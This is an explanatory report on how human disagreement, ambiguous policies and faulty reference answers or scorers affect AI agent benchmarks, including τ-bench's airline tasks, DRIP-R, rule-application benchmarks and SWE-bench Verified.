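Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement between annotators is just noise. They took 500 pairs of short sentences from five datasets and showed each pair to 50 workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. After the researchers removed unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable judgments, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 judgments each.

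If people disagree only because of noise, their judgments should form a single bell curve around the true value, with a wider curve for harder pairs. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten judgments and fitted two models to the rest: a single bell curve, and a model that could combine several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten judgments. A second peak that had appeared by chance would not help predict other people's judgments.

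For most pairs, the single curve did just as well, which supports the first view. But where the models differed, the one with several curves nearly always did better. About 20% of the pairs had a second peak that accounted for more than a fifth of the judgments. One dispute was over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Collecting more judgments on a pair like that would only make the two peaks clearer.

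Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also checked whether people disagreed because they lacked context. They took sentences from Wikipedia, replaced one word in each with a related word, and asked how likely the new sentence was to be true. Some workers saw only the two words, some saw the two sentences, and some saw the whole paragraph. The variance of the answers rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one example, people who saw only the words broadly agreed that "boating" may or may not imply "picnicking". After reading a paragraph about boating on a canal, many decided that it ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group still thought the answer was uncertain.

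The researchers call this second experiment exploratory because reading a paragraph takes more effort and tired workers give noisier answers. But tiredness should widen a single peak rather than create two, and the evidence for multiple peaks was also stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for single words.

The 20% figure can't be used to estimate how many agent tasks are disputed, because the workers had only brief instructions and were meant to use their own sense of what follows from a sentence. A shop can also settle whether it refunds delivery by writing a rule, which nobody has the authority to do for the meaning of "swat". But the context result is a reason not to assume that a longer policy document will produce more agreement.

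### One refund, several acceptable answers

In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021), Basile, Fell and colleagues argue that test scores should reflect the spread of human answers. One way is to compare a system's predicted probabilities with the shares of annotators who chose each label. If 60% of annotators label a comment offensive, a classifier that gives "offensive" a probability of 0.6 scores better than one that gives it 0.99.

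This doesn't carry over well to agents, because a refund has to be a particular amount. An agent that paid the managers' average of $43.60 would satisfy none of them. An auditor could run the agent many times and compare the spread of refunds with the spread of opinions, but an agent that matched the opinions would refund delivery to a random 60% of customers, which no shop wants.

It is more useful to ask reviewers for every answer they would accept. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a forced choice, where each reviewer must pick one. If all five managers consider both $40 and $46 reasonable, they don't disagree, and the evaluator should accept either amount. If three accept only $46 and two accept only $40, they disagree about how the shop should work. A forced choice could produce the same 3–2 vote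 in both cases.

Guerdan and colleagues found that accounting for disagreement between annotators matters when choosing a model as a judge. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The model that looked best under the usual forced-choice method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable ratings.

### DRIP-R, a benchmark with no correct outcome

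In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous customer-service tasks. They used GPT-4.1 to look for unclear passages in Amazon's public return policy, and two experts checked the results. For example, the policy requires items to be in "original or unused condition" but doesn't define that phrase. In one task, a customer wants to return headphones they tested for two hours, a wall adapter they used once and a laptop cover they never opened.

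There are 40 tasks, each paired with ten customer personalities, which makes 400 scenarios. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can read the policy and use tools such as an order lookup. Each conversation ends in one of seven outcomes: a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a refusal, a replacement, a transfer to a human, or the customer giving up.

Because no outcome is uniquely correct, model judges give scores from 1 to 5 instead of a pass or fail. They score qualities such as how well the policy justifies the outcome and whether the agent addressed the customer's request. For how well the policy justified the outcome, GPT-4.1 scored 3.81, GPT-5 3.78, gpt-oss-120b 3.43 and Qwen3.6 2.70.

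The four models all chose the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and each chose a different one in 13.3%. If each model had picked its outcome at random, with the frequencies seen across all four models, all four would have agreed in about 1.5% of scenarios.

Different readings of the policy don't explain all of this disagreement. When the team ran each model three times on 98 scenarios, two runs of GPT-4.1 matched 69.5% of the time, compared with 34.2% for two runs of GPT-5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 matched each other 21.1% of the time. So GPT-5 is inconsistent from run to run as well as different from GPT-4.1, though some of the inconsistency comes from the simulated customer, whose replies also varied.

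The choice of tasks also lowered agreement. From a shortlist of 60, the team kept all 35 tasks on which a model gave different outcomes over three runs, and only five of the other 25. The 4.2% figure therefore applies to tasks selected for disagreement, and models would probably agree far more often on ordinary returns.

Human annotations give more direct evidence, although they cover only ten tasks. Without seeing what any model had done, annotators ticked every outcome an agent might plausibly choose. They found an average of 4.1 plausible outcomes per task, but they disagreed about which answers were acceptable, and their lists matched exactly only 10% of the time.

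Scoring without pass and fail still requires an agreed standard. When pairs of annotators scored the same conversations, they gave identical scores 23% of the time. Their average weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more heavily, was 0.04, barely above chance. Borkakoty and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' ambiguity, but acknowledge that the sample was small and the scales subjective. They produced the labels for calibrating the judge through discussion and adjudication. Small differences between models on these scores shouldn't carry much weight. The figures on how often models agree are more reliable because they use the outcome each agent recorded.

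Customers with more neurotic personalities got slightly better outcomes relative to the company's interests, even though the tasks were designed so that personality had no bearing on which outcomes were plausible. Each decision might be defensible on its own, but treating customers differently because of their personality is hard to defend as legitimate variation.

### Choosing a remedy

Neither view of disagreement is enough for agent tasks. Some parts of a task leave no room for interpretation. An agent that refunds the wrong customer, or tells the customer about a refund it never issued, has failed under any reading of the policy. Other parts may have several acceptable end states. A good evaluator can be strict about the first and flexible about the second, and the benchmark's author has four main ways to handle the parts that need flexibility.

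The simplest option is to accept several outcomes, which requires only rescoring. If the script for the kettle task accepts either amount in the database and either amount in the message, it will pass an agent that refunds $40 and promises $46, so it has to accept only matching pairs. It should also compare repeated attempts, or it will pass an agent that refunds delivery to one customer and refuses the next in the same situation.

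A long list of acceptable outcomes makes a task too easy. If 4.1 out of seven outcomes are acceptable, as in the DRIP-R annotations, an agent that chose at random would pass about 59% of the time. The list may also omit a defensible outcome that nobody thought of, such as the policy loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 used in an airline task from τ²-bench.

Another option is to let the agent ask the user for missing information. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deleted information from tasks that models could already do and gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every selected task from MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, at least once in three attempts. With one piece of information missing, its success rate fell to 60.5%, and asking raised it to 73.7%. With two pieces missing, it fell to 38.7%, and asking raised it to 80.6%.

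Questions interrupt people, delay the work and can wear down trust, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too much and Gemini models asked too little. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalises both faults. The evaluator also needs a way to score an agent that stops and waits for an answer. *AM-Bench* (2026) tracks requests for clarification separately from completion, because waiting can be the right choice even though it leaves the task unfinished. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and carry on, and agents that show no sign of noticing the missing information. In the kettle task, an agent that writes "I have assumed that delivery is included" has done something useful that a database check would miss.

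If agents can ask questions, the benchmark's author also has to decide what the simulated person will answer. Pu and colleagues knew the answers because they had deleted them from complete instructions. If the shop never had a rule about delivery, the author must invent one. The simulated person must also be someone who could plausibly know the answer, and a customer can't be expected to know the shop's internal rules. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines which questions users can answer in software tasks. The kettle task would need a simulated supervisor, and all the agents would have to run again.

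If an author has to decide on a rule anyway, rewriting the instruction is usually simpler. Borkakoty and colleagues tried this on 80 scenarios by adding text that resolved the ambiguities in the policy, and the average score for following the policy rose by 0.26 points. Adding rules that dictated the outcome worked less well, because some of the dictated outcomes conflicted with the agent's reasoning. The experiment measured judges' scores, so it doesn't show that the models then agreed on what to do.

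Rewriting a task means running the agents again, and the new task no longer tests how an agent handles an unclear policy. A small change in wording can also create a different task. In an example from Pu and colleagues, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request with a different answer. After a rewrite, someone who hasn't seen the reference solution should work through the task again.

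The last option is to drop the task. This takes almost no work and lets the author keep the stored results for every other task. Basile and colleagues oppose testing only on items that people agree about, because it hides how difficult the real work is. Dropping tasks can also change what a benchmark covers. If 20 of 100 tasks involve damaged goods and 12 of those are underdetermined, dropping the 12 reduces the share of damaged-goods tasks from 20% to 9% (8 of 88).

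The best remedy depends mainly on whether the author knows what the task was supposed to test. If the shop has a delivery rule that somebody forgot to include, the author should restore it. If the shop leaves the decision to its staff, accepting both amounts is more honest than inventing a rule. A clarification tool is worth the effort when the benchmark is meant to test whether agents notice missing information. Dropping the task makes sense when nobody can say what the rule should be and the reviewers can't agree on a list of acceptable outcomes.

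## Can a benchmark contradict its own rules?

Sometimes a benchmark's stored answer breaks its own policy. The airline part of τ-bench is the best-documented case, because several groups have repaired the same 50 tasks and disagreed about what was wrong with them. Faulty tasks explain some of GPT-4o's low score when Yao and colleagues released the benchmark in 2024. It passed only about 35% of the airline tasks, and they concluded that agents struggle to follow unfamiliar policies.

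### How τ-bench marks an airline task

In each task, a simulated customer contacts an airline to change a flight, cancel a booking or complain about a delay. The agent has the airline's policy and tools for changing a database of reservations. As in the retail tasks, the evaluator compares the final database with the one the reference solution produces, and it can also check the agent's messages. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this criterion rigorous and deterministic. It is deterministic, since the same final database always gets the same result, but the evaluation doesn't use the policy. If the reference solution breaks a rule, any agent that obeys the rule will fail the task on every run.

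Steps that change the database matter most. *SABER* (2025) fitted a regression to the trajectories of three models on τ-bench. Each additional deviation in the number of database-changing steps cut the odds of success by 55–92% on airline tasks and by 87–96% on retail tasks. This result nearly follows from how the benchmark is scored, but it shows how much depends on the reference solution being right, since one extra or missing travel voucher can decide whether a run passes.

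### Repairing the fifty tasks

The second version of the benchmark, τ²-bench, kept the airline domain and its 50 tasks. Amazon then published a corrected copy called τ²-bench-verified. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) explains that this kind of correction treats a mismatch between the stored answer and the policy as an error in the answer, and changes the answer to match the policy.

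Researchers at Princeton instead dropped 24 of the 50 tasks, for reasons they list in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Some reference solutions contained mistakes, such as the wrong passenger details. Others required something the policy forbids, such as cancelling an ineligible flight. Some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks requested actions that were impossible because the dates were in the past.

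Sierra, which maintains τ-bench, released a third version, τ³-bench, in 2026. Its announcement, *τ³-Bench* (Sierra, 2026), credits outside audits, especially Amazon's, for many of the fixes and mentions several contributions from Anthropic. It says the updates correct wrong expected actions, resolve ambiguities and tighten the evaluation criteria. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) compared the task files and found that 29 of the 50 airline tasks had changed. (Sierra's summary gives 27, but its itemised table lists 29.) The wording of the airline and retail policies stayed the same. Every fix altered the customer's script, the reference solution or a check on the agent's behaviour.

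Sierra's announcement doesn't compare scores before and after the fixes, but Princeton publishes results for 13 agents on both the full set and the 26 remaining tasks. The best accuracy is 58.8% on the full set, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, and 83.1% on the cleaned set. The averages are 44% and 62%. If both tables cover the same agents, they must have passed about 25% of their attempts at the dropped tasks. Those tasks may have been harder than the rest, so wrong verdicts may not explain the whole difference. Correcting the dropped tasks and rescoring the agents on them would help separate the two causes.

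The effect is larger on measures of consistency. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that errors and ambiguities in the airline tasks had caused the benchmark to understate frontier agents' pass^5, the chance that an agent passes a task five times out of five, by nearly 50%. An agent can sometimes pass an ambiguous task by happening to choose the interpretation stored in the benchmark, but it will rarely do so five times in a row.

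The older tasks are still in use. In November 2026, OpenRouter, which routes requests to many AI model providers, listed GPT-5.1 first on τ²-bench's airline tasks, at 80.0%. OpenRouter uses the tasks to check whether different providers serve the same model equally well. A wrong ground truth does less harm there, because it lowers every provider's score alike, than it does when someone compares that 80% with a score from τ³-bench.

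### An audit that starts from the policy

Auditors often start from failed attempts. Cao, a researcher at Amadeus, started instead from the policy documents for τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. For each clause, the first stage of the audit asked four questions:

- Does the clause cover the situation?
- Does it deal with edge cases?
- Does it combine clearly with other clauses?
- Does it depend on an assumption that nobody wrote down?

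The second stage covered tasks that agents had failed. A task counted as affected if the agent had relied on an unclear clause and a competent human employee could have defended the same decision.

The audit found 17 policy loopholes, as Cao calls them, 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. When a task depends on a loophole, the policy doesn't determine a single correct answer. Cao separates loopholes from conflicts, where no reading of the policy allows the stored answer. Airline task 44 is a conflict. Its reference solution cancels insured flights, although the policy says insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons and the customer has neither reason.

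Three models each attempted all 164 tasks four times, for a total of 1,968 attempts. Five of the loopholes appeared in failed attempts, and they affected seven airline tasks.

| Passes in the airline domain | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven affected tasks | 32.1% (9 of 28) | 42.9% (12 of 28) | 35.7% (10 of 28) |
| Other 43 tasks | 64.5% | 48.3% | 40.7% |
| All 50 tasks | 60.0% | 47.5% | 40.0% |

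GPT-5 did best on the other 43 tasks and worst on these seven. Removing the seven raises its score by 4.5 percentage points and the other models' scores by less than one point each. GPT-5's lead over Kimi grows from 12.5 to 16.2 points, but the order of the three models stays the same.

The models were also less consistent on the affected tasks. Cao measured consistency by the variance of a model's four results on a task, which is 0 when all four agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.110 on the affected tasks and 0.068 on the others.

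Cao argues that ordinary difficulty can't explain these results, because difficult tasks should hurt the strongest model least. But if some tasks are so hard that all three models do about equally badly on them, the score of the model that does best elsewhere will drop the most. This weakens Cao's argument, and the individual attempts are better evidence that ordinary difficulty isn't the explanation.

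In task 27, for example, a customer complains about a delayed flight. If a customer complains and "wants to change or cancel the reservation", the policy lets the agent offer a travel certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The reference solution issues a $150 certificate and leaves the booking alone. In one attempt, GPT-5 took the clause to mean that a change had to come first, so it changed the flights and then issued a $150 certificate. It had performed every action in the reference solution, but it failed because the changed flights made its final database differ from the reference solution's. All 12 attempts at this task failed.

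Task 2 depends on the same clause, and the people who examined it reached different diagnoses:

- Cao considers the stored certificate defensible, because "after" might describe the usual order of events rather than a requirement.
- Sierra classed the certificate as an incorrect action and removed it from both tasks in τ³-bench.
- Choi and colleagues kept the certificate and concluded that the policy was at fault.

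The strict reading seems stronger because wanting to change or cancel is part of the clause's opening condition, and the lenient reading works only if that part is ignored. If the strict reading is right, tasks 2 and 27 have contradictory ground truths, and Cao's list of underdetermined tasks shrinks from seven to five, a large change for one judgment about one clause. Cao classified the tasks alone, with AI tools suggesting candidates, and acknowledges that calling a reading reasonable is partly subjective.

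The sample is also small. If the 28 attempts behind GPT-5's 32.1% were independent, as Cao's confidence intervals assume, the standard error would be about 9 points. But the four attempts at each task tend to succeed or fail together, and counting each task once raises the standard error to about 14 points. GPT-5's drop of 32 points is probably still too large to be chance, but the drops of about five points for Kimi and Mistral could easily be chance.

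Some failures were unrelated to the policy. Seven of Kimi's 16 failures on the seven tasks came from attempts that ended early because of tool errors or missing data. In two attempts at task 5, Mistral offered compensation because it treated the customer's false claim of gold membership as true. These failures still count towards the averages in the table.

τ³-bench offers some outside support for Cao's list, since all seven tasks are among the 29 that its maintainers changed. If the two selections were unrelated, the chance of that would be 1.6%. But auditors and maintainers probably both look hardest at tasks that agents fail, which makes some overlap likely.

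None of the retail tasks was affected, because the tools enforce a rule missing from the policy. The retail policy doesn't specify whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it, but modifying an order changes its status, and the tools then reject any further change. The airline tools let an agent act on either reading of an ambiguous rule, and the airline policy warns that they don't check whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation. Cao suggests that complicated policies are harder to build into tools. Two domains are too few to separate the effect of complicated rules from that of permissive tools.

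### The basic-economy rule

Tasks 32 and 45 concern basic economy, the airline's cheapest tickets. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket, but it lets customers with any ticket, even basic economy, move to a different cabin if they keep the same flights. Suppose an agent upgrades a booking from basic economy to economy, then changes the flights because the ticket is no longer basic economy. Each step looks permissible on its own, but the policy doesn't specify whether an agent may do one after the other.

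In task 32, the customer has three basic-economy seats from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami and wants a nonstop flight on the same day. The customer is willing to upgrade if the agent explains that the ticket is basic economy. The reference solution upgrades the booking and then changes the flights. In task 45, a customer with a family emergency asks for a refund, then for a different date, then for insurance. There the reference solution looks up the reservation and refuses everything. (An agent that does nothing can also pass refusal tasks of this kind, which is a separate problem.)

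τ²-bench requires the two-step route in task 32 but fails agents that take it in task 45. Cao found that GPT-5 and Kimi each tried the route in one attempt at task 45 and failed. On task 32, Kimi reasoned that the restriction still applied after an upgrade. Each of the three models also made one failed attempt that combined the upgrade and the flight change in a single tool call. Only one of the 12 attempts at task 32 passed.

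The maintainers dealt with this in τ³-bench by rewriting the customers' scripts. In task 32, the customer now asks the agent to upgrade first and then change the flights separately. In task 45, the customer refuses to upgrade under any circumstances. Cao calls these opposite answers to the same policy question and considers them the strongest evidence that the clause is ambiguous.

The revised tasks no longer contradict each other, however. An agent that believes the two-step route is allowed can pass both, because the customer in task 45 won't agree to it. Task 32 still fails an agent that believes the route is forbidden, though nothing in the policy shows that this belief is wrong. The answers in τ³-bench are now based on the permissive reading, but the policy doesn't state it, so anyone writing a new basic-economy task would have to infer it from the existing answers.

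Cao would instead add one sentence to the policy, barring agents from proposing an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for it. That sentence gives the right result in both tasks and covers future ones. The drawback is that every airline agent reads the policy, so changing it means rerunning all 50 tasks, while rewriting the two scripts means rerunning only those two.

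Tasks 13 and 29 in τ²-bench raise a similar question about cancelling a ticket and booking a new one to avoid a forbidden change. The reference solution for task 13 transfers the customer to a human, while the one for task 29 makes the change. All three models suggested cancelling and rebooking in task 13, but Kimi transferred the customer in all four attempts and passed every time. On task 29, Kimi passed at most two of four attempts.

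### Nine more benchmarks with written rules

The problem extends beyond airline policies. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks that ask a system to apply written rules to a case. Two, WorkArena++ and TheAgentCompany, give agents multi-step office work. Most of the others ask for a single answer, such as an amount of tax. Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks they could inspect and often checked only selected cases, so their findings show what can go wrong but not how often.

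The task in RuleArena Tax is to calculate how much tax a person owes. In one case, the tax is $7,102 and the credits are $8,192, which leaves −$1,090. Under the tax form's instructions, a negative result becomes zero. The person's other taxes exceed their payments by $703, so they owe $703. The program that produced the reference answers left out the zero rule and stored a refund of $387. Adding the rule changed 27 of the 300 stored answers. The refund is a label error because it breaks a written rule, and nobody is likely to defend it.

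In LegalBench's SARA tax questions, the stored answers were sound but the scorer deleted decimal points before reading a number. One model answered $259,487.13 when the stored answer was $259,487. The scorer read the response as 25,948,713 and rejected it. The same fault would let it accept $2,594.87, an answer 100 times too small. The scorer accepts answers within about 10% of the stored one, using the test

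|p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1

where p is the number it read and r is the stored answer. If r is 0, p must lie between 0.09 and 0.11. The scorer reads only whole numbers, so no answer can pass the four test questions where the correct tax is zero.

A third fault affected ConditionalQA, which asks questions about policy documents. If a model submitted no valid answer to a question, the scorer left that question out of the average instead of giving it zero. GPT6 Luna had 24 missing answers out of 285 and Gemma 4 31B had 53, because their output didn't fit the format that Xiao and Cai required.

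Xiao and Cai rescored the same responses after correcting each fault:

| Benchmark | Haiku 5.5 | GPT6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleArena Tax, passes out of 300 | 209 → 224 | 241 → 261 | 195 → 220 | Luna, Haiku, Gemma | Same |
| LegalBench SARA, passes out of 96 | 8 → 91 | 9 → 87 | 8 → 88 | Luna, then Haiku and Gemma tied | Haiku, Gemma, Luna |
| ConditionalQA, average score | 58.6% → 58.6% | 52.3% → 47.9% | 58.0% → 47.2% | Haiku, Gemma, Luna | Haiku, Luna, Gemma |

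The correction changed the order of the models on SARA, but neither order is reliable. Each model answered each question only once, and the gap between first and last place was one answer before the correction and four after it. The main finding is that every model's score rose by about 80 percentage points. On RuleArena Tax the order stayed the same, though Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 answers to four.

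Rescoring shows that more answers match, but not that the models reasoned correctly, so Xiao and Cai read the responses whose verdicts had changed in RuleArena Tax. In 48 of the 61 newly accepted answers, the model explicitly applied the zero rule. In the other 13, it reached a subtotal of zero without explaining why. One of Gemma's responses matched the corrected answer despite a $1,000 error in adding up the tax credits. The credits exceeded the tax either way, so the zero rule hid the mistake.

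### When a benchmark's parts agree or disagree

OpenExempt, a benchmark on how much of a bankrupt person's property the law protects from creditors, contains a conflict that is harder to settle. In one record, an intermediate step caps an exemption at $4,450 for a car worth $8,200, but the final reference solution uses the same exemption to protect the full $8,200.

The two figures come from different programs. The first program applies the exemption once, and the second applies it again to the remaining $3,750. The benchmark's own annotations allow two claims, with a combined limit of $8,900, so the first program looks wrong if the annotations are right. Xiao and Cai don't certify either figure as legally correct. They found the same conflict in 33 of the 100 records they compared.

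The intermediate figures are in the answer key, and later tasks also give them to the model as steps already solved. To test whether this matters, Xiao and Cai wrote a modified task with 69 cases that spelled out who owned the property and which exemptions applied. With the original figures, Haiku got 50 cases right, GPT6 Luna 66 and Gemma 65. Correcting the figures raised Haiku and GPT6 Luna to 68 but didn't help Gemma, which got 64. With no figures, all three models got every case right. Because these were new responses to a changed task, they show how wrong intermediate answers can mislead a model, but they don't measure how far off OpenExempt's published scores are.

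Running OpenExempt's code again wouldn't have revealed the problem, since the same code reproduces the same figures. Checking that a program's output matches the expected answer can also miss errors. DeonticBench includes reference programs that apply tax law, and one of them should grant a $2,000 exemption for the taxpayer, Alice, and a second for her father, Bob. The program instead omits Alice and counts Bob twice, so the total is still $4,000 and the final answer passes. The same program would give the wrong exemption for a family with no dependants.

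The two agent benchmarks had evaluators that were looser than their instructions. A scheduling task in WorkArena++ allows a gap of at most one hour between requests. The evaluator applies that limit only to tasks labelled "tight", but this task is labelled "tight priority", so it gets a limit of 24 hours. In TheAgentCompany, an agent must tell three managers what their equipment will cost and whether their budgets cover it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies with the expected totals but the opposite conclusions about the budgets, and the evaluator gave them full marks. No agent produced the schedules or replies used in these tests, so the tests don't measure how often agents benefit from the looser evaluators.

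### Identical inputs with different labels

Finding these contradictions took careful reading, but a computer can easily find one kind, in which the same input appears more than once with different labels. One can also calculate the minimum damage these conflicting labels must do.

Suppose five records in a test set are identical, and four carry the label "violation" while one carries "no violation". A model that answers "violation" every time disagrees with one label. If it answers "no violation" every time, it disagrees with four. It can't tell the records apart, so no fixed answer does better than one disagreement. For a group g with a_g records of one label and b_g of the other, the minimum is the smaller of the two counts. Adding up over all groups gives

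minimum disagreements = Σ_g min(a_g, b_g)

Answering at random doesn't beat this bound on average. If the model answers "violation" with probability q, the expected number of disagreements in the example is (1 − q) × 4 + q × 1, which is never less than one.

Xiao and Cai applied this to PolicyGuardBench, where a model reads a policy and a summary of what a web agent did, then decides whether the agent broke the policy. They looked at a stricter version of the benchmark, released to stop the training and test sets from sharing trajectories. Its test set has 11,545 records, and 143 of them fall into 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels. A model that gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least two labels in one of these groups and at least one in each of the others. That adds up to at least 61 disagreements, or about 0.5% of the test set, so the model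 can't score above about 99.5%.

One pair shows why we can't tell from the count which label is wrong. The policy forbids opening account pages in an admin system when the risk is high. The summary lists two actions, a click on "REPORTS" and an unknown action. One copy is labelled as a violation and the other isn't. A pair like this has no majority to follow, and in larger groups the majority could have repeated the same mistake. Both labels might also be right about the original trajectories, if the unknown action opened an account page in one and not in the other. The fault would then lie in the summary, which leaves out what the unknown action did.

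If each input has one right answer, at least 61 of the labels are wrong. The true number could be much higher, because this count leaves out records that share a wrong label and inputs that mean the same thing in different words. Separating the training and test sets did not resolve the conflicts. The original test set had 22 conflicting groups and the strict one has 60, because moving records put more of the matching copies in the same set.

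The bound has little direct use for agent tasks because their instructions are rarely identical. It would be zero for τ-bench's airline tasks, even though tasks 32 and 45 conflicted over the same rule. An auditor could group tasks by the clause that decides them and look for opposite outcomes within each group. Someone would have to judge which clause decides each task and whether differences in the customers' circumstances matter, so the result would no longer be a mathematical guarantee.

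### Keeping the answer and changing the policy

Amazon's approach assumes that the policy is right when it disagrees with the stored answer, while Choi and colleagues assume the reverse. They point out that companies often write down their rules imperfectly. A policy might offer compensation when "a flight is delayed and the customer requests a modification", although the company meant to compensate everyone who was delayed. An agent that follows this wording would wrongly refuse delayed customers who didn't request a modification.

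To study such cases, they looked for τ-bench tasks that four strong models consistently failed and selected those where the policy, rather than the models' ability, seemed to be the cause. They kept the reference solutions as the true requirements and sorted the policy's supposed faults into three types:

- **A scope that is too narrow.** The policy says that insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons, but the reference solution to airline task 44 cancels insured flights for other reasons.
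- **A missing exception.** The retail policy allows an exchange only for a different version of a product, but the reference solution to retail task 18 replaces a broken chair with an identical one.
- **A false condition.** The airline policy links compensation to changing or cancelling a flight, but the reference solution to airline task 2 gives a certificate without either.

The researchers wrote three variants of each affected task: a simpler version, one with a different customer or product, and a more complicated one. This produced 21 tasks for the airline and nine for the shop. The agent works through the tasks in sequence, and a developer tells it when its behaviour differs from the true requirement. Their system, PolicyBank, stores what the agent has learned about when it may use each tool and revises those notes after each correction. Existing memory systems treat the written policy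 as fixed and had almost no success on these tasks. PolicyBank closed up to 82% of the gap to a human oracle.

When a benchmark's stored answers contradict its rules, the maintainers sometimes change the rules. SOP-Bench, a set of tasks based on business procedures, includes cases of referral abuse. Its original rule was to act on the category of abuse with the highest score. In one case, "No Violation" had four points and misleading advertising had three, so the rule called for no action, but the stored answer was to close the account. Xiao and Cai report that the maintainers kept the answers and amended the rule to give priority to categories that require closure. All 200 stored actions now match the amended rule. The maintainers called the amendment a clarification, although the written rule had changed.

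The chair is PolicyBank's most persuasive example, since a shop that exchanges goods would presumably replace a broken item with the same one. The other two are doubtful, because Cao found no reading of the policy that permits the stored answer to task 44, and the maintainers removed the certificate from task 2. Choi and colleagues were testing whether an agent learns from correction, so they needed mismatches between policy and requirement, and it didn't matter which side was originally mistaken. It matters a great deal in an ordinary benchmark, where the agent gets no corrections and has only the policy to guide it. An agent that learns from stored answers will also learn their typing errors, so if the kettle task's reference solution listed $64, the feedback would teach the agent to overpay.

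## Why did human-checked coding benchmarks still contain broken tasks?

Yao and colleagues wrote the reference solutions for τ-bench themselves, and some were wrong. The main coding benchmarks take their solutions from working fixes in real software projects, and professional developers have also reviewed the tasks. Even so, audits in 2026 judged at least 16% of the tasks in one such benchmark and about 30% in another to be defective.

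### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a task

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where users report bugs and request features by opening an "issue". A developer who has a fix submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often includes new tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from these records. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the 2,294 tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing.

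The instruction is the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the environment is the project's code before the fix. The developer's fix is the reference solution, which coding benchmarks call the gold patch. The evaluator runs the tests that failed before the fix and passed after it, plus others (a median of 51) to check that nothing else broke. The agent has to pass all of these tests without seeing them.

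This method takes little work and guarantees that every gold patch passes its own tests, but it doesn't check whether a different correct fix would also pass. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, and the person who opened the issue couldn't know what that change would be.

One task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The developers decided to phase out the setting, so the hidden test requires a warning, in exact words, that the setting is unused and will be removed in version 0.24. An agent would fail if it made the function obey the setting or worded the warning differently.

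### The 2024 review

The scikit-learn task appears in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which describes how 93 developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently labelled each task from 0 to 3 for how underspecified the issue was and how far the tests might reject valid solutions. The most severe of the three labels counted for each question, and a 2 or 3 on either question removed the task.

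The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear instructions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including other problems, the review removed 68.3%, leaving about 540. OpenAI kept as many of the hardest remaining tasks as it could and drew the rest at random to make the 500-task SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible ones.

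A task was removed if any one of its three reviewers objected, but many defective tasks can survive this rule if defects are common to begin with. Suppose 600 of 1,000 tasks are defective and each reviewer independently misses 40% of the defects. All three miss 0.4³ = 6.4% of them, so about 38 defective tasks survive. If the reviewers also wrongly reject 100 of the 400 sound tasks, 338 tasks remain, 11% of them defective. Real reviewers tend to overlook the same defects, which would raise that share.

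The job was also hard. To notice that a test is too strict, a reviewer has to think of a correct fix that the test would reject, and not all of these developers already knew the codebases. False passes got less attention, since reviewers could report them only in a comment box for other problems. (UTBoost, a later project, looked for them by writing extra tests.)

### The 138 tasks that o3 kept failing

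By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, looked into whether the models or the tasks were to blame. The company's o3 model had attempted the benchmark 64 times, and 138 tasks were left that it didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. They found material defects in 59.4%:

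| Main defect | Share of the 138 | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a specific implementation ("narrow" tests) | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour missing from the instruction ("wide" tests) | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

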